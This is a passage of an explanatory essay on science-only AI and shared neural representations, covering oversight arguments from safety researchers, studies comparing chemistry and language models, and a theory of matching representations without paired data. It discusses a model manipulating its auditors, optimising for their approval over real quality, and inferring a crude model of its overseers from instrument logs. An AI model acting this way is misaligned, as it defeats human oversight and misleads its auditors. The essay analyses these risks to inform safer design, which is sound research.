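# Shared representations in science-only AI: what they reveal to overseers and what they reveal to the model

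## The science-only model and the two effects of shared representations

A science-only model is an AI system trained only on scientific, engineering or mathematical data, with material about people deliberately left out. The idea comes from AI safety research, where researchers often worry that a very capable system that understands human psychology well could use that knowledge to deceive or manipulate the people overseeing it. A system that had never learned about people would lack the knowledge to do this. It might still predict how proteins fold or design alloys, and its developers could check the results without wondering whether the model had tailored them to please people.

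Neural networks trained separately on different data often arrange what they learn in similar ways, which complicates this plan. The similarity helps overseers, the people and tools that inspect a model and decide whether to trust it, because a model is easier to interpret when its internal concepts resemble human ones. But it might also let the model connect its own concepts to human ones, starting from a few fragments about people that slipped into its data.

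### Why leave people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest early case for avoiding knowledge of people. By "human models" they meant learned models of what people want or approve of, as well as attempts to imitate human thinking. Most safety proposals at the time relied on such models, because nobody knows how to write down human values and learning them from people's judgments looks like the way around that problem. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more engineering work on systems that don't use them.

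Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about auditing. Suppose developers ask an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, to design a mass transit system for a new city. They first run it in a sandbox on invented city data, and its designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the city should build one depends on whether the system models its judges. What people approve of after a limited look is different from what they want on reflection. A system that models the judges can aim for their approval directly, and if bad designs that look good are easier to find than good designs, its search will tend to find the bad ones. A system that models only transit cannot aim for approval in this way. A design that looks good is therefore more likely to be good when the system's knowledge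 is about transit than when it is about what impresses auditors. In information-theoretic terms, modelling humans raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, which makes the audit less independent.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that the model's ignorance of its auditors doesn't fully solve this. When auditors reject a flawed design, the developers debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this selects for whatever gets past the auditors, even if the model knows nothing about them. They consider this pressure weaker because it acts once per round of debugging rather than throughout the system's own search. That seems right for a handful of rounds, but it is less obvious for a laboratory that iterates thousands of times.

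Another argument is that a bug in a system that encodes human preferences may make it pursue the opposite of those preferences, whereas the same bug in a theorem prover would produce bad proofs. OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem while fine-tuning GPT-2. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. The team was asleep during the run, and by the time anyone looked, the model was producing fluent, sexually explicit text, which the human raters had instructions to mark lowest.

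Kumar and Garrabrant also claim that human modelling is very close to human manipulation in the space of possible designs. One reader of the post was unconvinced and gave the counterexample of a police department data scientist who fits a logistic regression to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That system is plainly not dangerously close to one that plots the perfect crime, but a logistic regression doesn't search for plans. The claim is more worrying for a system that does, because its planner can use a good predictor of human reactions.

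In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described such a training scheme, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, and use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal computations, to ensure that it reasons only about topics inside its sandbox. Hubinger wanted both measures because he thought it likely that the best possible STEM system would, in the limit, develop goals that set it against humans, and he hoped that the absence of human modelling would make such goals easier to prevent. He also noted that a model that reasons only about permitted topics could still build other models that reason about forbidden ones. To prevent this, he suggested either stopping the network from running any internal optimisation or ensuring that any optimisation it runs is short-sighted.

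Restricting an AI to science limits its usefulness. Hubinger thought that protein folding or nanotechnology might be enough to justify building a STEM AI, but it could not help anyone align other AI systems, since its safety comes from not thinking about people. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without improving the understanding of alignment.

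Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a difficulty that bears on the inspection half in a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). His main counterargument to avoiding human models was that it rules out human oversight of the system's thinking, because a model that has to satisfy human overseers is likely to learn about them. Garrabrant held that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks, that both deserve effort, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah doubted that any path to success involves very little human modelling, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. The difficulty he raised is greatest when the overseers' verdicts feed back into training. If inspectors only look and never adjust the model in response, it learns nothing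 from them, but they also give up the easiest way of fixing what they find.

### How much of people remains in science

All of this assumes that science can be separated from people. Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that the separation is imperfect, since even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. A commenter on the 2019 post went much further, arguing that any practical set of concepts is already implicitly human, with quantum field theory as the only possible exception. Attempts to define harmful side effects without reference to human values, for example, must still specify which states of the world count as the same, and in practice that grouping follows what people care about.

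The reply was that the goal had always been to avoid particular hazards, such as a system manipulating its operators, rather than to achieve human-independence, and that a definition of "human-independent" is wrong if it implies that only fundamental physics is safe. The commenter did not fully concede, answering that reducing the total amount of human modelling might leave a system in which the remaining human modelling is mostly implicit and hard to understand.

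The reply is right about the aim. The model has to be unable to predict and steer its overseers, but it can still contain some information about people. The commenter's last point still holds, though, and it is a particular problem for Hubinger's scheme because an inspector would have the most trouble seeing a small, implicit residue of that information.

A hypothetical company trains a model on molecules and instrument logs. Each record holds a compound's structure and the masses, voltages, temperatures and pressures that an instrument recorded for it. The developers remove the papers, patents and email, but they miss a few stray traces, which are fragments of information about people left in scientific data. One operator field contains a surname that someone forgot to blank. The timestamps cluster in the daytime and thin out for two days in every seven. In a control script, someone has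 left a comment asking colleagues not to restart the pump before lunch.

Cleaning the data more thoroughly would remove names and comments, but not every trace of the people who chose to make the molecules, because the molecules themselves reflect those choices. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested whether a simple classifier could identify who made a molecule from its structure alone. They used ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological activity, and kept 1,815 authors who each had more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules. They encoded each structure as a 2,048-bit fingerprint of the chemical fragments it contains, and split the data so that molecules with the same core skeleton never appeared in both training and test sets. The correct author was the classifier's top guess 27% of the time and among its top five guesses 60% of the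 time. A dummy model based only on how often each author appears had the correct author in its top five 0.15% of the time.

In a follow-up, they trained another model to predict whether a compound acts on a given protein, giving it only the protein's identity and the list of author probabilities, with no information about the compound's structure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652. The same kind of model with the actual fingerprints scored 0.656. Neither score is high, but on this data the habits of laboratories predicted activity about as well as a basic description of the chemistry. Training a model to predict activity from such data therefore rewards it for learning something about the chemists.

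Blevins and Quigley supplied author names as labels during training, and an "author" in their data stands for a laboratory or group. A model trained without those labels might well form clusters that match laboratories but not represent a laboratory as a place with people in it.

### Scientist AI, which is supposed to know about people

Traces like these would do little harm to the Scientist AI, a proposal with a confusingly similar name, because it is meant to understand people. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero are developing it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a model meant to explain everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". They divide agency into the actions open to a system, its goals and its intelligence, and they plan to limit the actions and goals while letting intelligence grow.

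*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. The core of the system is a Predictor that estimates the probability of a statement given the data. The pipeline rewrites most ordinary text as a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached, so even a large number of web pages asserting that the Earth is flat would teach the Predictor about the people who wrote them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens when people act on it. The Predictor can forecast that an agent will lie, but the design gives it no incentive to lie itself. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such Predictors are.

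The public interface that Fornasiere and colleagues sketch would refuse questions about how agents behave, but this restricts the users and leaves the knowledge in the model. A Scientist AI fails if it acquires goals during training, while a science-only model fails if it acquires knowledge of people. For the science-only model, it therefore matters a great deal how much it can infer from a stray trace of that knowledge.

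### Representations, translation maps and anchors

How far it can lead depends on how a network stores what it has learned. When the chemistry model processes a molecule, it encodes the molecule as a vector, a list of numbers called the molecule's representation. All such vectors together form the model's representation space. Formally, a representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. The information is in how the vectors relate to one another, and the individual numbers mean little by themselves. A standard way to record these relations is the kernel, the table of inner products ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)⟩ for all pairs of inputs. An inner product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way.

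A toy case with two numbers per molecule shows why the kernel, the set of inner products between molecules, matters more than the coordinates. Suppose one model places ethanol at (1, 0), methanol at (0.96, 0.28) and benzene at (0, 1). Another model, trained from a different random start, places them at (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0). Each molecule has a different vector in the second model because the whole space is rotated by 90 degrees, but the inner products are the same. In both models they are 0.96 for ethanol and methanol, 0.28 for methanol and benzene, and 0 for ethanol and benzene.

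That quarter turn is a translation map, a function *T* that sends a representation in one model to the representation of the same thing in the other, so that *T*(*f*(*x*)) is close to *g*(*x*), where *g* is the other model's encoding. Researchers call the search for such a map "aligning" the spaces, which is unrelated to aligning an AI's goals. The map is easier to find with anchors, which are items whose representations are known in both spaces. In the toy case, if the map is a rotation or a mirror image, ethanol alone leaves one possible rotation and one possible mirror image, and adding benzene shows which is correct. In zero-pair translation, which is harder, researchers use no anchors and try to match the two spaces by shape alone, much as one might match an unlabelled map of a country to a labelled one by its coastline.

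Zero-pair translation can work only if the models' representation spaces have matching shapes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They expect the agreement to grow as models get larger and learn more tasks. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) restates this as agreement "up to some transform". A translation map has to supply that transform.

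Researchers dispute the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts shared structure between models but rejects the claim that they converge on an underlying reality. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, since a special-purpose system may rely on shortcuts that other models don't share. They add that two models can't converge on information that only one of them has. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". A science-only model is an unusual case under both limits, because it may be very broad within science and its developers have deliberately kept it from learning about people. If they succeeded completely, its representation space would contain nothing about people for a map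 to translate, but stray traces in the data leave something there.

### One map, wanted and unwanted

Suppose inspectors find a quantity inside the chemistry model that rises for records made late on Friday. To interpret it, they need a map from the model's concepts to their own, which they could use to work out that the quantity means "the operators are about to go home". Isolation requires that the model not have that map. The model should represent only a regularity in its logs, which might help predict when an instrument will drift out of calibration. If the model could make the same translation, it would contain the information that people watch the instruments and the times when they are away.

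If the chemistry model arranges its concepts much as human language does, overseers can interpret it more easily, but the model may also find it easier to infer what its restricted data left out. If its arrangement is very different, the model has less to go on, but overseers can't confirm what it is or isn't thinking about. This conflict is internal to the STEM AI proposal, which needs restricted data to keep the model ignorant and transparency tools to keep overseers informed.

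The two effects of shared representations partly conflict. Overseers can learn a lot from representations that cover only bonds, charges and pressures, and isolation has to block the representations of people. But to check a model for a concept of "operator", overseers must be able to recognise that concept.

Arguments about this conflict tend to run together three separate claims, which go here by the names existence, recovery and use.

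Existence means that some function translates between the two sets of representations. Without further conditions, this is almost trivial, because a lookup table can always link two finite lists of distinct vectors. A substantive claim must specify the type of function, such as a rotation or any linear map, and the amount of error allowed. The map must also work on items that weren't used to construct it.

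Recovery means that a given party can find the map, so one party may be able to recover it when another cannot. The overseers can run any molecule they like through the chemistry model and compare the results with a model of human language. The chemistry model has only its own vectors and a handful of traces. Even zero-pair translation requires both spaces, and the chemistry model does not have access to the language model's space.

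For the model, use means that finding the map gives it a working understanding of people, good enough to predict and perhaps influence what they do. Suppose the chemistry model somehow matched one of its clusters to the human concept "operator". It would still lack information about what operators want or how they respond to a false alarm. The overseers already know people, so for them the question is whether the map gives them a working understanding of the model.

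None of these claims guarantees the next. A translation map may exist that nobody can find, and a party that finds one may gain little from it. Preventing the model from recovering a map also doesn't guarantee that it will learn nothing about its overseers. The chemistry model might work out from its logs alone that something restarts the pump after an error, is absent at night and reacts faster to some faults than to others. That would be a crude model of its overseers, built without human vocabulary or a translation map. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that rests on isolation would have to rule this out as well.

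## Measurements of how similar trained models are, from language models to models of molecules

Existence is the easiest of the three claims to investigate, because researchers can give two trained models the same inputs and compare the resulting vectors. They usually compute a similarity score between 0 and 1 and take a high score as a sign that a fairly simple translation map would work. They rarely build the map itself.

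### Two similarity scores

To compute a score, researchers run the same *n* inputs through both models and collect the vectors in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input. They then subtract each column's average. The most common score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each model stored a single number per input, this would be the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists. With longer vectors, it amounts to comparing the two models' kernels entry by entry. Rotating a space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score, so the two toy models of ethanol, methanol and benzene, which differed by a quarter turn, would score exactly 1. The reverse also holds. When CKA equals 1, a rotation or reflection, a shift and a change of scale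 will carry one set of vectors onto the other. That is existence in a strong sense, at least for the inputs tested. A score of 0.8 carries no such guarantee.

Neighbour overlap is a simpler measure. For each input *i*, researchers list its *k* nearest inputs in model A and in model B, and count how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

If two models share, on average, three of each molecule's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap is 0.3.

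The two scores can differ widely. For example, two models might both place ten alcohols far from ten aromatic compounds but arrange the members of each group in unrelated ways. CKA will be close to 1, because the gap between the groups is much larger than the distances within them, so it misses the differences in how the models arrange each group. Neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 will be about 0.11, since each molecule has nine others in its group and the models agree on the nearest only by chance. But neighbour overlap ignores distances, so one model could move the groups a hundred times further apart without changing the score. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) calls scores like CKA cardinal and scores like neighbour overlap ordinal.

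A map that gets only the groups right could be enough for an overseer to tell whether a vector stands for an alcohol, but identifying which alcohol would require a map that also gets the neighbours right.

### The dispute over calibration

Huh and colleagues based their case for convergence mainly on neighbour overlap. Bangachev and colleagues point out that the original paper already reported only a very weak trend with CKA. The 2026 dispute is about whether that trend is real.

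*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two ways in which bigger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. The first is width, because unrelated sets of vectors score above 0 on CKA, and wider ones score higher. For idealised random features, the chance level is roughly *d*/*n* for *d* dimensions and *n* inputs, so 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs give about 0.1. The chance level for neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, and doesn't depend on width. The second is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer models have 900 layer pairs, and deeper models have more, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

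The paper corrects for this by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each input is matched with a random partner, and repeating the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. It then counts only the amount by which an observed score exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. After this calibration, CKA and other global scores mostly stopped growing with model size. Agreement between vision and language models about which inputs are neighbours remained, but agreement about how far away those neighbours are did not.

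In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration can erase a trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the effective dimension of the representations, so calibration lowers some models' scores more than others'. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude only that global convergence remains an open question.

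In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the argument mixed up two distinctions, local against global and relations against distances. To separate them, they joined all the inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that both models' trees contained. Larger models agreed more on these links, even after calibration, but the agreement weakened as the researchers required the links' lengths to match too. Shi and colleagues answer that in the pairs of vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree score largely repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1.

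The finding that models agree on which items are close neighbours has therefore held up best against criticism. But the evidence for it comes from models trained on photographs, captions and video, much of which shows or describes people.

### Untrained models can score higher than trained ones

Shuffling corrects for chance, but two networks can also resemble each other because engineers built them in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, checked for this with 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

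Calibration would not have removed this effect. With five neighbours among 800 problems, the neighbour overlap expected by chance is below 0.01, and the overlap between the untrained models was far higher. A plausible reason is that a network with random weights still tends to turn similar texts into similar vectors, and these networks share most of their basic design.

Usama and Chang's results show that a CKA of 0.6 between two trained models is not, by itself, evidence that they have learned the same things. The paper also concludes that training makes initially similar models less alike, and that the remaining similarity is left over from shared architecture and data. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the score would also fall if training replaced an arrangement based on the wording of the problems with a smaller shared arrangement based on their meaning.

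They also found that models were more alike on the problems they failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. They attribute this to models spreading their attention widely over the text on hard problems, which blends away the features peculiar to each model. Mathematics showed the reverse, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed end up working alike. They describe this as an explanation after the fact, and it rests on 200 problems. If it held more widely, it would matter for a science-only model, because much of science leaves little freedom in how to get the right answer.

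### Sixty models of matter

We can infer little from language models about a model that has never read ordinary text. The closest available evidence is *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 59 models, most of them trained only on molecules, materials or proteins.

Many of the models were interatomic potentials, networks that take the positions of atoms and predict the energy of the whole structure and the force on each atom. Others read molecules as SMILES strings, which write a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). Some protein models used amino-acid sequences, and others used three-dimensional structures. Edamadaka and colleagues also included three general language models, versions of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. The total of 59 is somewhat inflated because it counts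 sizes, training sets and prompts separately. The three language models account for nine entries, and three families of interatomic potential (Orb, EquiformerV2 and MACE) account for nearly half the list.

They drew structures from five datasets, with 50,000 from each of the four collections of molecules and materials, and recorded each model's last hidden layer. Where a model produced one vector per atom, they averaged over the atoms to get one vector per structure. Their main score, CKNNA, is a hybrid of the two described above. It sums the products of the two models' centred kernels, as CKA does, but only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models:

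Align(*K*, *L*) = Σᵢⱼ α(*i*, *j*) *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ.

Here *K* and *L* are the centred kernels, and α(*i*, *j*) is 1 if *j* is among the 25 nearest neighbours of *i* in both models and 0 otherwise. Dividing by √(Align(*K*, *K*) · Align(*L*, *L*)) gives a score with a maximum of 1.

Models that take the same kind of input agreed most. String models and interatomic potentials agreed less, but their scores were still higher than the best that Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models, even though a string such as CCO contains no coordinates. The dataset made this agreement easier, because QM9 consists of very small molecules close to their lowest-energy shapes, and a list of which atoms are bonded to which already contains most of the information about such molecules. Protein sequence models and protein structure models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best cases for small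 molecules.

When given SMILES strings, the general language models agreed strongly with the chemistry models that read strings. They agreed with the interatomic potentials about as much as the specialised string models did. This is good news for overseers, because a model trained on the internet seems to arrange small molecules somewhat as a model trained on atomic forces does. There may therefore be a usable map between what people have written about chemistry and what a science-only model has learned of it. But the language models had presumably read a lot of chemistry, and in the comparison with string models, both kinds of model received the same characters. The result is also only about molecules, so it isn't evidence that the interatomic potentials contain any other part of what a language model represents.

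### Does accuracy bring models together?

If accurate models are converging on one description of matter, better models should have more similar representations. Edamadaka and colleagues tested this with 1,000 structures from OMat24, a large dataset of inorganic materials. The models compute energies from different reference points, so the researchers first fitted a linear formula to each model's predictions, estimating energy from the number of atoms of each element. They compared only the part of the energy that the formula left unexplained. The lower a model's error on that part, the more its representations resembled those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model.

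Edamadaka and colleagues found a similar trend on QM9, with a different best model and a global score. The one clear exception was MACE-OFF, a potential trained on organic molecules, which predicted QM9 energies well but looked unlike the other strong models. They suggest that it learned a solution that works only for that kind of chemistry, and note that it does worse than Orb V3 on a broader molecular benchmark. This fits Huh and colleagues' caveat that their hypothesis may not hold for special-purpose systems, which may rely on shortcuts.

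Training data could explain part of the trend on materials. UMA and many of its closest competitors trained on OMat24, and models trained on that dataset will tend both to predict it more accurately and to represent it as UMA does. Other results from Edamadaka and colleagues support this explanation. On familiar materials, models with the same training data and different architectures agreed more than models with the same architecture and different training data. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to an EquiformerV2 model trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on an older materials dataset.

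Because shared data has such a strong influence, there is good reason to expect a science-only model and a language model to represent bonds similarly. There is much less reason to expect this for people, since a few stray traces of them in scientific data hardly amount to shared training data. Bangachev and colleagues provide some support for this from English vocabulary. Across pairs of language models and text-embedding models, agreement was higher for frequent words, and the disagreement behaved like noise proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is a word's frequency. By that rule, a word 100 times rarer has ten times the noise. Nobody has checked whether the rule holds for surnames in an instrument log, but it would be surprising if rare things there were represented better.

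In astronomy, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, in *The Platonic Universe*, gave images and spectra of galaxies to various vision and astronomy models and found that neighbour overlap generally rose with model capacity. In a later version of the paper, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose checking such agreement against the physical parameters that astronomers already use. That would test convergence on reality better than comparing models only with one another, because models can share a mistake.

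### How many dimensions the models use

The vectors in these models typically have hundreds of entries, but the points they describe may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional even though it sits in a three-dimensional room. The number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface is its intrinsic dimension.

Edamadaka and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension, *d*, from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of points have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. The share falls to about 3% in five dimensions and 0.1% in ten, because most of the volume around a point in a high-dimensional space lies far from it, so the two distances are nearly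 always similar. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of *d*.

The estimated number of dimensions the models used was about 5 for QM9, about 8 for sAlex (a dataset of materials near equilibrium), and about 10 for OMat24 and the large molecules of OMol25. Models with different architectures and training data gave fairly similar values on the same dataset, although models whose vectors encode a structure's orientation in space used more dimensions than those whose vectors don't.

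Five or ten dimensions are few enough to make a simple map between models plausible, but having the same number of dimensions is weak evidence that one exists. The surface of a ball and a flat sheet are both two-dimensional, yet no rotation turns one into the other. The estimated number of dimensions also depends on the inputs. A representation of people could add directions that a test set of crystals would not reveal.

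### Agreement through ignorance

Edamadaka and colleagues then gave the models structures unlike those in their training data. For most of the interatomic potentials, which had been trained on inorganic materials, these were the large organic molecules in OMol25.

The study compared the information in the models' representations using a measure called information imbalance. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in one model and checks where it ranks among that input's neighbours in the other. If the nearest neighbour in model A is nearly always the nearest in model B, A contains most of B's information about which inputs are close. The reverse need not be true, so the measure can show that one model's representation is richer than another's.

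On familiar materials, the weaker models differed from one another, each with its own imperfect solution. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly and contained almost the same information. They had collapsed onto representations that left out features needed to describe the molecules, and they now grouped by architecture rather than by training data. Agreement on close neighbours was lower for the unfamiliar molecules than for the familiar materials, but global agreement was higher.

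A high global score can mean that two models have learned the same thing or that neither has learned much. Usama and Chang saw something close to this in language models on problems the models couldn't solve. If inspectors show a science-only model text about people and find that its vectors resemble another network's, the resemblance could come entirely from the architecture, because the text is so far from anything in training. The inspectors might mistake it for hidden knowledge of people, and they would need other evidence, such as a successful prediction about people, to tell the difference.

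### A second study of the same model families

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, also report convergence. Some of their numbers point the other way.

They compared seven interatomic potentials, five from the MACE and SevenNet families and two versions of Orb-v3. The MACE and SevenNet models are equivariant, which means that their design guarantees that forces turn correctly when the structure is rotated, whereas Orb-v3 has no such guarantee built in. Li and Walsh extracted 282,847 vectors, each for a single atom in its surroundings, from 27,136 crystal structures. The raw spaces were not directly comparable and even had different numbers of dimensions, so Li and Walsh described every atom by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors. For an atom with vector *e* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the new description is

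*z* = [cos(*e*, *a*₁), …, cos(*e*, *a*ₖ)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each model computes its own vectors for the same anchor atoms, and the resulting lists can then be compared across models.

With 100 anchors, elements from the same group of the periodic table clustered together in all seven models. An untrained MACE network showed no such chemical structure, so training must have produced it. Li and Walsh also used Procrustes analysis, which rotates one model's points to fit another's as closely as possible, and scored how well the points matched. Pairs of models from the original MACE series scored above 0.86. But neighbour overlap stayed below 0.38 for every pair of the seven models, and it was close to zero between Orb-v3 and the equivariant models.

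The models represent a material as a whole in fairly similar ways, but their representations of how two forms of it differ match poorly. In one example, Li and Walsh took two crystal forms of titanium dioxide and computed the vector from one to the other in each model. The cosine between MACE-large's vector and those of the other six models ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. For a complex oxide considered as a whole, the corresponding figures were between 0.79 and 0.87 for five of the six.

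Li and Walsh interpret their results as agreement on a single global structure with differences in local detail. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Walsh describes the work as moving materials models "toward Plato's 'ideal' reality". But near-zero overlap between leading models of the same physics seems a large difference to attribute to local detail, especially when agreement on neighbours is the part of the hypothesis that has held up best for images and text.

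Li and Walsh disagree most with Edamadaka and colleagues about Orb-v3. The latter found that its conservative version, which derives forces from the energy, agreed strongly with MACE and EquiformerV2, and that only the direct version agreed weakly. Li and Walsh tested both versions and found that each shared almost no neighbours with the equivariant models.

Differences in method may explain some of this. Edamadaka and colleagues compared averages over all the atoms in a structure, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms. An average mostly reflects which elements are present and in what proportions, which any competent model has to encode. Single atoms are a harder test because many oxygen atoms in a crystal dataset have almost identical surroundings, so tiny numerical differences may decide which of them counts as nearest. The anchors may also contribute, since Li and Walsh report that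 neighbour overlap was considerably higher in the original spaces than after their transformation. A fair test would compute both scores on averaged and single-atom vectors from the same models, with and without the anchors.

Both studies also report raw scores without calibrating them by shuffling. This is probably a small problem for Edamadaka and colleagues' main result. They fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, and with 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, the chance level for neighbour overlap is about 0.0005. It matters more for their global comparison on QM9, which used only 1,000 molecules. A larger problem is that the headline scores include whatever similarity untrained networks of the same designs would show. In language models, untrained networks scored higher than trained ones. Li and Walsh tested a single untrained network and judged it from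 a plot, which is too little evidence to show that chemistry is different.

### Existence without recovery

The measurements suggest that shared representations exist in a limited form. Many independently trained models of molecules and materials arrange their inputs similarly enough, at a broad level, that a simple map could probably carry the representation of an element or a class of compounds from one model to another. It is doubtful that such a map would preserve fine distinctions. That is a reason for caution about finding a concept such as "operator" in a chemistry model, since it would be a minor feature in a space devoted mostly to chemistry. It would be more like the difference between two forms of titanium dioxide than the difference between an oxide and a metal.

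A more direct way to test whether a map exists between two models' features is to build one and check it on inputs not used to build it. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Chorna, Tisi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this by measuring how well one model's features can reconstruct another's. None of these chemistry studies includes surnames or timestamps in its inputs, so even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the models represent atoms similarly, not people.

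The reason the scores don't measure recovery is simpler. Before computing them, the experimenters have to pair the entries so that row *i* of both tables describes the same thing. In Edamadaka and colleagues' definition, a pair might be a molecule's atomic coordinates and the SMILES string for that molecule. Li and Walsh's anchors are also known pairs.

The similarity score depends on knowing which rows of the two tables describe the same molecule, as the shuffling used for calibration shows. Shuffling the rows of one table changes none of its vectors, so both clouds of points keep the same shape, but the score drops to chance. Someone who had the two clouds without the pairing would have to find it, and even ten molecules allow 3,628,800 possible pairings. Whether the shapes alone determine the right pairing is a question of identifiability, which the score can't settle because it is computed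 with the pairing already known.

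## Theory: when structure alone determines a translation

The shapes of the two clouds can either determine a single pairing or allow several. Three concepts are enough to show the difference.

### Three concepts in each of two models

Suppose a chemistry model places concepts P and Q 3 units apart, Q and R 4 units apart, and P and R 5 units apart. Another model represents the same concepts as points 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which point stands for which concept. Points 1 and 2 are 4 units apart, 2 and 3 are 5 units apart, and 1 and 3 are 3 units apart. Only one of the six ways to match the concepts to the points keeps every distance the same. The sides of length 3 and 4 meet at Q in the chemistry model and at point 1 in the other, so Q must be point 1. By the same reasoning, P must be point 3 and R must be point 2.

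If the distances are 3, 4 and 4 in both models, two matchings fit. The concept at distance 4 from both others is still recognisable, but swapping the other two changes no distance, so telling them apart requires an anchor at one of them. If all three distances are 4, all six matchings fit.

Concept frequencies can help determine the matching when distances alone are not enough. Suppose three concepts are equally far apart, but one makes up half of the data, another 30% and the last 20%. If both models learned from data with these proportions, only one matching pairs concepts of equal frequency.

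With more than a handful of concepts, researchers state the puzzle as the Gromov-Wasserstein problem. The task is to match the points of space A to those of space B so that the distances change as little as possible. In symbols, it is to find the matching η that minimises

Σ |*d*ᴬ(*i*, *k*) − *d*ᴮ(*j*, *l*)|² η(*i*, *j*) η(*k*, *l*),

where the sum runs over all points *i* and *k* in A and all points *j* and *l* in B. Here *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are the distances in each space, and η(*i*, *j*) is the share of the data that the matching assigns to the pair of *i* and *j*. These shares must add up to each point's frequency in both spaces. With a frequency of one third for each concept, the correct matching of the 3-4-5 triangles costs 0. Swapping P and Q raises the cost to 0.44, and swapping Q and R raises it to 1.78. For triangles with three equal sides, all six matchings cost 0, so even a perfect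 search would have to pick one at random.

### The symmetry theorem

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, worked out when the answer is unique. They treat the data as points on a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, and each model as a coordinate system for that surface, much as two map projections give different coordinates to the same Earth. If *f* and *g* are the two models' encodings, the correct translation map is

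*T* = *g* ∘ *f*⁻¹.

The translation takes a vector back to the data point it came from and encodes that point with the other model. Computing this directly requires knowing which data point each vector came from, so nobody can do it without pairs. Without them, we can observe only the distances between vectors and how often vectors fall in each region of the space.

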